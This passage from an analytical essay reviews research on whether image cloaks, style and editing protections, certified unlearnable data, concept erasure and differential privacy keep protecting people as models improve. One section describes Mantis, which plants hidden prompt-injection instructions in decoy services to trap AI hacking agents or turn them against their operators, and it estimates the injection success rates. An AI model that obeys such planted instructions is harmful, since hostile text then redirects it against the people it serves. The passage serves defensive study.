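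The argument that users can't respond with a better cloak does not depend on those dates. Once a trainer finds a technique that resists the cloaks of 2020, it can train on pictures from 2020 and ignore everything the user posts afterwards, so a better cloak in 2021 doesn't help. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues illustrated this with a user who had cloaked half their pictures with the original Fawkes and half with version 1.0. Version 1.0 had previously fooled the recognizer every time, but with this mix the recognizer made errors only 6 percent of the time. A single unprotected picture can also undo much of the protection, and many people already have unprotected pictures online.

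The trainer also does not have to give up accuracy on everyone else. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues combined MagFace with a more robust recognizer that the system used only when MagFace had low confidence, which happened for fewer than 2 percent of ordinary pictures. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

They conclude that people need legislation, because a cloak has to defeat every future recognizer while the trainer needs only one that works. The argument against permanent protection is convincing, but it doesn't establish how soon a cloak will fail. A few years of protection could still be worth having for someone who would have posted the pictures anyway. Someone who posts them only because of the cloak ends up worse off than without it.

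### Protections against style imitation

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, reached a similar conclusion about tools that stop image generators from learning an artist's style. They tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures, and human judges chose between its imitations and those of a model fine-tuned on unprotected pictures. Judges should prefer the imitation from protected art about 50 percent of the time if protection does nothing, and almost never if it works perfectly.

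Glaze did worse than its developers reported, even when nobody tried to bypass it. Judges preferred the imitation from protected art 30 percent of the time, while the original evaluation implied at most 10 percent. The difference apparently came from small changes in the fine-tuning software and settings, which artists can't control. When Hönig and colleagues first cleaned the pictures with widely available image tools, the median artist's figure rose above 40 percent for all three protections. An imitator who tried four methods and kept the best result did about as well as with unprotected art.

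Most of the tools that defeated the protections already existed when the protections came out, so a more thorough test could have revealed those failures beforehand.

Glaze's developers have disputed some of this research and responded to the rest with updates. They objected that IMPRESS, an earlier removal method, relied on automated scores and worked poorly on artists who were not already famous. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) still describes the real-world effect of IMPRESS as contested. Hönig and colleagues addressed both objections by using human judges and contemporary artists, and their best method did about equally well on historical artists (42.2 percent) and contemporary ones (43.5 percent). However, their judges were online workers, because most of the artists they approached did not want to take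 part.

Updates to Glaze and Mist released after the user study did not stop the same methods. Hönig and colleagues told the developers about their results before publication, and Glaze then released version 2.1, which they say protects against the specific attacks they describe. But it cannot protect pictures that artists had already posted, and a forger can mix those with newer ones.

Martin and colleagues found that the changes made by Glaze and by Nightshade, a related tool, had a regular structure tied to the content of the picture in every case they examined. Applying both tools to one picture made the changes easier to detect. A future detector can learn any such regularity from the public tools, so these protections may become easier to remove.

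### Newer editors and newer protections

Recent studies disagree about how well old protections still work, partly because they measure different things. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, found that 54 to 78 percent of edits matched the user's instruction as well or better when the image was protected. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model, so the result does not cover newer ones. Their measure may also understate protection, because an edit can match the instruction perfectly yet no longer resemble the person in the photograph, which may be what that person wanted. *BODYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for protections against software that digitally undresses people, argues instead that earlier evaluations probably overstated protection, and that standard image-quality scores do not measure whether the abuse was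 prevented.

Averages also hide large differences between artworks. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) applied six protection methods to 300 artworks. When every artwork received the same method at the same strength, 18 percent fell below the researchers' threshold on one measure of style, but among the hardest quarter, 48 percent did. After strong cleaning, about half of all artworks fell below the threshold even at the highest protection strength tested.

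Kang and colleagues can predict fairly well which artworks these will be and warn artists before they post them. But to apply the predictions to a different image generator, they first adjust them using artworks already tested on that generator, which is impossible if the generator doesn't exist yet. They also leave open whether the pattern holds for protections designed for transformer-based generators such as FLUX.

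Two studies recomputed the perturbations of PhotoGuard, a 2023 method, for newer editors and got different results. In *Copying As Defense*, PhotoGuard changed the success rate of edits by at most four percentage points on FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit. In *VETO*, with the same limit on pixel changes, it reduced the success rate on FLUX.2 from 70–83 percent to 6–20 percent. The tests used different pictures and different automated judges, which may explain some of the gap. But FLUX.2 is newer than FLUX.1 Kontext, so these results don't support the idea that a method gets weaker with each generation of editors.

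The new methods in both papers do much better on the models they target. The method in *Copying As Defense* cut the average success rate of edits from 81.4 to 24.0 percent, though the paper doesn't test it on other editors or on pictures that someone has cleaned. VETO tuned its perturbations on a compressed version of FLUX.2 and reused them on four related models. On those models, edits succeeded 1 to 6 percent of the time for protected pictures, compared with 67 to 77 percent for unprotected ones. This suggests that the protection may carry over to the fine-tuned copies and smaller versions that follow a major release, but it isn't evidence that it would work on the next architecture.

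*VOID* (2026) offers the best evidence that protection can carry over to later models. It tuned perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022, and reports that they beat rival methods on FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 Klein, which have a different architecture. The edited pictures had badly distorted colours and content. If this result holds up, some weaknesses persist across a change of architecture, as one might hope from Frank and Niles-Weed's theorem about attacks that depend on the data.

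### Testing in order of release

A defender can measure how well a safeguard works on newer models by tuning it only on models released before a cutoff date, then testing it unchanged on later ones. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) uses this kind of design, making protections once on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and reusing them on versions 2.1 and XL. The test on XL also needs a higher resolution and a different training recipe, so it measures the combined effect of those changes and the new model.

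Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran a longer test on ordinary image classifiers. They perturbed pictures by up to 16/255 per pixel to fool four networks available in 2015, then tried the same pictures on 14 others dating from December 2015 to October 2020. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the 14.

| Network | Date | Ordinary pictures | Perturbed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Dec 2015 | 76 | 8 |
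| ResNeXt-101 | Nov 2016 | 79 | 15 |
| Dual Path Network | Jul 2017 | 80 | 25 |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85 | 49 |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82 | 26 |
| SWSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82 | 44 |
| ViT-16 | Oct 2020 | 83 | 57 |

The perturbations became less effective, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues slightly overstate the decline when they call them nearly ineffective against later models, because even the last network lost 26 points of accuracy.

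Release date also poorly predicts how well any one network resists the perturbations. The two networks from May 2019 have the same architecture and the same accuracy on ordinary pictures but were trained differently, and one resisted much better. The 14 networks provide fewer than 14 independent tests, because 11 of them belong to the ResNet line, as did one of the surrogates.

The trend would have been hard to extrapolate. The highest accuracy on perturbed pictures rose by 41 points in the 29 months to May 2018. A defender who expected the same rise over the next 29 months would have predicted 90 percent by October 2020, but the actual figure was 57 percent. None of these networks reached 90 percent on ordinary pictures.

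Retrospective tests also tend to overstate how well a safeguard works. Researchers in 2026 who use only surrogates from 2022 still know which architectures came next, and may have kept the ideas that happened to work on them. VOID's result could be biased in this way. A defender can avoid this bias by publishing the protected pictures now and letting others test them on each new model.

### Does a more capable adversary always do better?

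Published evidence on how success varies with the capability gap between adversary and defender is thin. The closest thing to a trend comes from Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*. They used general-purpose image models to clean pictures protected by six schemes and report that larger and more advanced models removed protection better. Two of their experiments compare the same four open models, listed here from oldest to newest, with results in percent:

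| Cleaning model | Protected faces recovered | Watermarks still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 63 | 88 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 64 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 78 | 26 |
| FLUX.1 | 76 | 26 |

The oldest and smallest model did worst in both experiments, but the newer, larger models did not improve steadily. Stable Diffusion XL removed every watermark, while its two successors left about a quarter. On faces, Stable Diffusion 3 beat XL despite having less than a third as many parameters. GPT-4o, a stronger commercial model, recovered few of the faces that Stable Diffusion 3 had missed, raising the total by less than one point.

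Four models are too few to separate the effects of size, date and design, and these experiments varied only the adversary's model. Zhang and Yang's privacy simulations varied the defender's model, but tested only one smaller model. These results don't support a formula for predicting how well protection will hold against a model ten times as capable. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to make two of the schemes resistant by including the cleaning model in the tuning, but failed, so a defender cannot count on gaining resistance by tuning against the adversary's own tools.

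### Putting a limit on drift

A defender can still get a guarantee about later models by assuming that the population changes slowly. Let μ₀ be today's population and μₖ the population after *k* generations of models. If each generation moves the population by at most δ in total variation, the triangle inequality gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu_k,\mu_0)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{TV}(\mu_i,\mu_{i-1})\;\le\;k\,\delta.$$

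The radius of the ambiguity set therefore grows in proportion to the number of generations. The same holds for Wasserstein distance, but KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality and can grow faster. For example, four small, equal shifts in the same direction produce about 16 times the KL divergence of one shift.

In the invented table, P's worst average over reweightings of A, B and C is 20 + 45*r* at radius *r*. Four shifts of 0.05 bring the radius to 0.2, which raises the bound from 20 to 29. The next table also gives the bounds if D, the most harmful of the four models under P and Q, can enter the population.

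| Shifts of 0.05 | P, only A–C | Q, only A–C | P, with D | Q, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 24.5 | 30 | 26.5 | 30.5 |
| 4 | 29 | 30 | 33 | 31 |
| 6 | 33.5 | 30 | 39.5 | 31.5 |

The choice between P and Q depends on how long the safeguard has to last. If only the shares of A, B and C can change, P has the better bound for four generations and Q from the fifth. If D can appear, Q has the better bound after four. The second case is more realistic, since new generations bring new models, but it requires an upper limit on the harm from models that nobody has seen. If the defender can retune after every generation, the radius starts again from the new population each time, so it doesn't accumulate and never has to exceed 0.05.

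The limit δ is an assumption because no data about past generations can establish it. In the classifier test, the highest accuracy on perturbed pictures rose by 7 points in the 11 months to November 2016. A defender who assumed it could rise no more than that in a year would have been wrong, because it rose by 24 points in the 10 months to May 2018.

Even if future shifts resemble past ones, they could well exceed the largest shift so far, just as a new model family could exceed the largest rise among the families left out of tuning. With four shifts on record and four more to come, there is a 50 percent chance that the largest of the eight will be a new one. A new architecture may also make the next few years unlike the last few, in which case 50 percent is too low.

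### Safeguards that depend on a flaw

Sometimes the defender knows which way the population will change. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a defence against language models that break into computers automatically. It uses prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model is supposed to treat only as data. Mantis sets up decoy services that look easy to attack. When a model breaks into one, the decoy's reply contains hidden instructions that trap the model in pointless work or turn it against the attacker's own machine.

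Mantis was over 95 percent effective in tests against attackers running on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but that figure only describes models from 2024 and earlier. Mantis exploits models' vulnerability to prompt injection, which developers have a strong reason to fix because criminals use prompt injection against ordinary customers. An attacker benefits from every fix by switching to a newer model.

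Unlike a cloaked photograph, Mantis is easy to update, and its operator can write new instructions when the old ones stop working. But updates help only while some instruction still works. Suppose a newer model obeys one hidden instruction in ten. If attempts were independent, 22 of them would give a 90 percent chance that at least one works. The attempts probably would not be independent, since a model trained to ignore one such instruction is likely to ignore similar ones. The decoys should last longer, because a break-in at a fake service reveals an intruder whether or not the intruder obeys the hidden instruction.

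Image protections have a milder form of the same problem. They depend on models being sensitive to small changes in pixels, and developers have ordinary reasons to reduce that sensitivity, such as handling noisy or compressed pictures. The safeguard in O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models depends on missing knowledge rather than a flaw in how a model processes its input. Progress can still weaken that safeguard by making the missing knowledge easier to supply, but fixing bugs in the next model does not change the weights already released.

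## Which safeguards come with proofs, and what do the proofs cover?

Certificates are proved upper bounds on harm. The adversaries they cover range from those close to one surrogate to every possible adversary, whatever it does.

### Unlearnable data

Unlearnable data are pictures or other records that their owner has perturbed slightly before publishing, so that people can still use them normally but a classifier learns very little from them. One common method adds the same faint pattern to every picture of a cat, another pattern to every picture of a dog, and likewise for other classes. The patterns are easier to learn than what cats and dogs look like, so a classifier trained on these pictures learns the patterns and then fails on ordinary pictures, which lack them.

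This failure can be easy to reverse. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures with an earlier protection of this kind. The model classified about 10 percent of unprotected pictures correctly, no better than guessing among ten labels. Fine-tuning it on 5 to 10 percent of the original pictures raised its accuracy to nearly 80 percent and barely changed its weights.

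A low test score for one classifier therefore doesn't show that nobody can learn from the data. Wang and colleagues define "true learnability" as a maximum over classifiers:

$$L(\Theta)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}A(\theta).$$

Here *A*(θ) is the accuracy of a classifier with weights θ on ordinary pictures, and Θ contains all the weights that a learning algorithm could select. This is a robust value in which the harm is accuracy.

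Nobody can compute this maximum. The owner doesn't know which architectures and algorithms to include, and even for one ResNet-18, the search covers about 11 million weights and can easily miss the maximum. As with distillation, the set of classifiers also can't include every possible one, because one trained on unprotected pictures would then be in the set, and no perturbation could lower the maximum.

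### A certificate around one surrogate

Wang and colleagues therefore bound accuracy only near a surrogate. The owner trains the surrogate on the protected pictures, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each of its weights, and measures the noisy network's accuracy on ordinary pictures. The owner repeats this 1,000 times. Let *h*_q(θ) be the accuracy that a share *q* of the noisy networks around θ do not exceed. If θ̂ stands for the surrogate's weights, then for every shift *v* no longer than η,

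$$h_q(\hat\theta+v)\;\le\;h_{\bar q}(\hat\theta),\qquad \bar q=\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and η is the certified radius.

The proof uses the overlap between two noise distributions with nearby centres. An event with probability Φ(*a*) under one distribution has probability at least Φ(*a* − η/σ) under another whose centre is η away. The proof applies this to the event that a network's accuracy is at or below some level. If that event has probability *q̄* around the surrogate, it has probability at least *q* around every centre within the radius.

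With *q* = 0.9, η = 1 and σ = 0.8, *q̄* is 99.4 percent, so the owner has to use nearly the highest of the 1,000 measured accuracies to bound 90 percent of the networks around every nearby centre. The number of draws also limits the radius that can be certified. At 99 percent confidence and σ = 0.25, that limit is about 0.33 with 1,000 draws and only about 0.79 with a million.

The table gives certified accuracies in percent for the protection that Wang and colleagues designed. The surrogates scored 10.3 percent on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 percent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels.

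| Noise σ | Radius η | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 11.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 13.4 | 1.4 |

These bounds are only slightly above guessing, and the pictures look nearly the same to people, since no pixel changes by more than 8/255. However, the bounds cover few adversaries.

### How small the certified region is

Wang and colleagues distinguish a certifiable adversary, whose trained weights fall in the certified set, from a general adversary, who may end up with any weights. They say almost all real attackers are general adversaries.

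They also trained ten ResNet-18 networks on the same protected pictures. The difference between two runs had a standard deviation of about 0.01 per weight. Over 11 million weights, that is a distance of about 33, while the largest certified radius is 1. Even if an adversary copied the owner's architecture and training data, the resulting network would probably be far outside the radius, and the certificate doesn't apply to other architectures.

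Wang and colleagues argue that the certified set still covers separate training runs, because the noise extends well beyond the radius and 0.01 is small compared with a noise level of 0.25. But the guarantee allows one noisy network in ten to exceed the bound, and trained networks are not typical noisy ones. At σ = 0.25, a typical noisy network is about 830 away from its centre, and practically none are as close as 33. So every network someone would actually train could be among the exceptions.

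Wang and colleagues' own figures include such an exception. With the earlier protection, the surrogate classified 14.7 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Without a constant that they added to make methods comparable, the certified upper bound on accuracy within radius 1 of the surrogate was 13.7 percent. The surrogate exceeds this bound even though it is at the centre of the certified set. An attacker who moved its weights by at most 2 raised its accuracy to nearly 60 percent.

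To improve on the earlier protection, Wang and colleagues add noise to the surrogate's weights while they compute the perturbation, so that it works against many neighbouring networks. They report that this lowers certified accuracy by up to 18.9 percent on 100 ImageNet categories. That must be a relative reduction, amounting to less than half a percentage point, because all the certified scores there are around 1 to 2 percent. They also report a reduction of up to 54.4 percent on CIFAR-100, an experimental result from a comparison with a one-pixel protection in which the attacker fine-tuned on the test pictures themselves.

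Results against general adversaries depended heavily on the training procedure. Under the new protection, three architectures trained in the ordinary way got only 10.0 to 10.6 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures right, and blanking out random patches of the pictures during training gave 12.1 percent. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed pictures, reached 85.0 percent, the same as on unprotected data. The one-pixel protection held adversarial training to 10.5 percent but allowed 57.7 percent when the trainer blanked out random patches.

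The method also requires the owner to control most of the training set. Wang and colleagues say that a small proportion of protected pictures in a clean dataset will not hinder training. Someone with only a few photographs in a scraper's large collection would therefore get little protection.

### All linear classifiers

A certificate for linear classifiers covers infinitely many adversaries, including ones very different from any surrogate. The best-known case is concept erasure, which hides an attribute by editing an embedding, a network's numerical representation of an input. For example, a company might want to share embeddings of biographies for job matching without revealing gender. The adversary is then a classifier that tries to predict gender from the embedding.

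*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves exactly when linear classifiers, which give an embedding *X* the scores *b* + *WX*, fail to predict an attribute *Z*. No such classifier has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every group defined by *Z* has the same mean embedding. This condition is equivalent to zero covariance between *X* and *Z*.

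To see why equal means are enough, average the scores within each group. For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality says that this cannot raise the expected loss:

$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(b+WX,\,Z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[\ell(b+W\,\mathbb E[X\mid Z],\,Z)\big]\;=\;\mathbb E\big[\ell(b+W\,\mathbb E[X],\,Z)\big].$$

The last expression is the loss of a constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, a classifier can lower its cross-entropy loss by making its scores vary slightly along the difference between them.

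The LEACE method makes the groups' mean embeddings equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the embeddings. It rescales the embeddings so that every direction has the same variance, removes the directions that vary with the attribute, and undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two groups, it removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, so little other information is lost. In a test on biographies, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance, and accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

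The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, because groups with equal means can still differ in other ways. Suppose an embedding is a single number that is 0 for every man, and for women is +1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both groups have a mean of 0, but a classifier that checks whether the number is 0 identifies everyone's gender correctly.

Even a linear rule can have a low error rate here. If there are as many women as men, the rule "woman if the number is above 0.5" is right 87.5 percent of the time. The theorem still holds, because it concerns convex losses and the error rate is not convex. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about AUROC, which measures how well scores rank people. In this example, a random woman's number exceeds a random man's 75 percent of the time.

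*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also points out that the guarantee applies to the whole population, not within each profession. Suppose the number is +1 for female nurses and male surgeons and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, and the four groups are the same size. The means for women and men are equal, but an adversary who knows someone's profession can infer their gender from the number.

Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can extend the proof to all nonlinear adversaries without either destroying useful information or knowing in detail how the data arose. They report that methods that erase an attribute for one family of nonlinear classifiers do not generalize well to other families.

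### A freshly trained adversary

The usual alternative is to train the network that produces the embeddings against an adversary that tries to recover the private attribute from them, and to stop when the adversary can do no better than guess. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested whether this also hides the attribute from other adversaries. The networks in the study read tweets and predicted either their sentiment or whether they mentioned another user, while the adversary tried to recover the race, gender or age of the tweet's author.

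The training adversary's accuracy settled at around 50 percent, which is chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the embeddings and trained a new attacker on them. The table gives the new attacker's accuracy in percent, with and without an adversary in the original training.

| Main task | Hidden attribute | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
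| Mentions | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The new attacker had the same architecture as the training adversary and learned from the same tweets, so neither a stronger model nor a different population explains the leak. It probably occurred because the training adversary had to learn from embeddings that kept changing, while the new attacker could train on the finished ones. The score in training understated the worst case, which can happen whenever the search for it is incomplete.

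Using several training adversaries at once gave mixed results. For sentiment and race, two adversaries raised the new attacker's accuracy from 56.0 to 57.4 percent, while five lowered it to 54.8 percent. In another test with ten adversaries, the first network could not learn its main task.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found similar leaks in newer methods. They compared methods on three text datasets, with two versions of the embeddings. Nonlinear attackers still did 8 to 14 percentage points better than chance against the best earlier method in each comparison.

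Obliviator reduces a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only when the embedding and the attribute to be hidden are independent. Exact independence would defeat every adversary, linear or not. But training can only bring a finite-sample estimate of that measure close to zero, so the evidence that Obliviator works comes from experiments, in which the performance of trained attackers fell to about chance.

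*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested its embeddings of biographies by training three kinds of new classifier to recover gender from them. The classifiers were right 54.3 to 56.8 percent of the time, compared with 53.7 percent for always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at predicting professions stayed between 73 and 75 percent. These results are much better than those from 2018, though a stronger attacker might recover gender more often.

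### Every classifier, on the wrong pictures

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, aim to protect pictures against every classifier by perturbing them to raise the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier for a given distribution of data. On CIFAR-10, their estimate of this error rose from 5.7 to 24.5 percent. They prove that their method never lowers the estimate if its steps are small enough.

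If the estimate is right, no adversary can train a classifier that labels more than about 75.5 percent of the protected pictures correctly. But a scraper wants to classify ordinary pictures, and the Bayes error of the protected ones doesn't limit accuracy on those. Suppose someone flips a random 20 percent of the labels in a dataset with two labels. No classifier can then match more than 80 percent of the labels, but the classifier that reaches that limit predicts every original label correctly.

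The experiments were more encouraging than the proof. A trained model's accuracy on ordinary pictures was 28.1 percent when Zhang and colleagues protected the whole training set and 69.7 percent when they protected half of it. An earlier method gave no protection when applied to half the set. But a scraper who could detect and discard the protected half would reach 91.2 percent, and adversarial training on the protected pictures reached 74.5 percent.

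### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does cover every adversary, though for a narrower kind of harm. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. It applies to a randomized procedure *M* that takes in a dataset and releases something, such as a table of statistics or a trained model. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible releases,

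$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

The procedure is almost as likely to release any given output without that person's data as with it. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output can multiply an adversary's odds that the person is in the dataset by at most *e*^ε. For example, if ε is 1 and the adversary starts with a 10 percent probability that the person is in the dataset, the odds are 1 to 9. They can rise to at most 2.72 to 9, a probability of about 23 percent.

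This holds for any adversary model, including ones nobody has built yet, and for any amount of computing power. Anything a model computes from the release is a function of the release, and applying a function cannot increase the ratio between the two probabilities. Other datasets may change the adversary's starting belief, but the release can still multiply the odds by no more than *e*^ε.

The guarantee requires adding noise, which makes the published results less accurate. To achieve ε = 1 when publishing how many people in a dataset have some disease, a hospital can add random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. This hardly matters for a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 2 nearly useless. The guarantee also weakens with each release. Ten separate releases with ε = 1 can together multiply the odds by *e*^10, which is enough to raise a belief from 10 percent to 99.96 percent.

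A differentially private photograph would be useless to its owner, because even friends could not recognize the person in it. Differential privacy requires the released picture to be about equally likely whoever it shows. If viewers initially think it is equally likely to show any of 1,000 people, then with ε = 1 the picture can raise their belief in the right person from 0.1 percent to at most 0.27 percent. The method suits a developer who trains a model on many people's data and can limit each person's influence on the result. Those people have to trust the developer to limit it, and a scraper has no reason to do so.

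Differential privacy does not hide facts about a population. A private study can show that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer can then charge a smoker more whether or not that smoker took part. For the same reason, it does not protect an artistic style. If the guarantee applies to single pictures, a generator can learn the style from what an artist's 500 pictures have in common. Treating all 500 as one person's data gives the artist a guarantee, but the generator could still learn the style from others who paint similarly. A privately trained model can likewise learn about weapons from information that appears in many documents. Filtering out those documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, addresses that harm more directly but has no proof.

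### What stronger proofs cost

A release that reveals nothing about an attribute to any adversary must be statistically independent of it, and this can rule out legitimate uses. Suppose half the people in a dataset are nurses and half are engineers, and women are 80 percent of the nurses and 20 percent of the engineers. If an embedding is independent of gender, any rule that predicts profession from it must label the same share *p* of women and of men as nurses. But 80 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men are nurses. The rule's error rate is therefore at least

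$$\tfrac12\,|0.8-p|+\tfrac12\,|p-0.2|\;\ge\;0.3.$$

Accuracy cannot exceed 70 percent, however good the erasure method.

Experiments show a similar tradeoff. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that an attribute became steadily harder to recover as its method kept fewer dimensions of the embedding. Akbari and colleagues found that erasure reduced accuracy more when they strengthened the link between race and sentiment in their data. They attribute this to biased estimates of the dependence, but when such a link exists in the population, part of the loss is unavoidable. They also found that erasure reduced accuracy less with embeddings from more capable language models, so some of the loss seen with older models was avoidable.

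In the example, an embedding can satisfy a certificate that covers only linear classifiers without losing any information about profession. Let the embedding be 0 for every engineer, and +1 or −1 with equal probability for every nurse. Its mean is 0 for women and for men, so LEACE's condition holds. A customer can tell everyone's profession by ignoring the sign. An adversary can do the same, and then guess gender correctly 80 percent of the time by calling every nurse a woman and every engineer a man.

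Unlearnable pictures are an extreme case because their owner wants people to see in them what classifiers should not learn. Someone who had never seen a cat could learn what cats look like from the protected pictures, so the information is still available to a learner that ignores the added patterns. A certificate for these pictures therefore cannot cover such learners.
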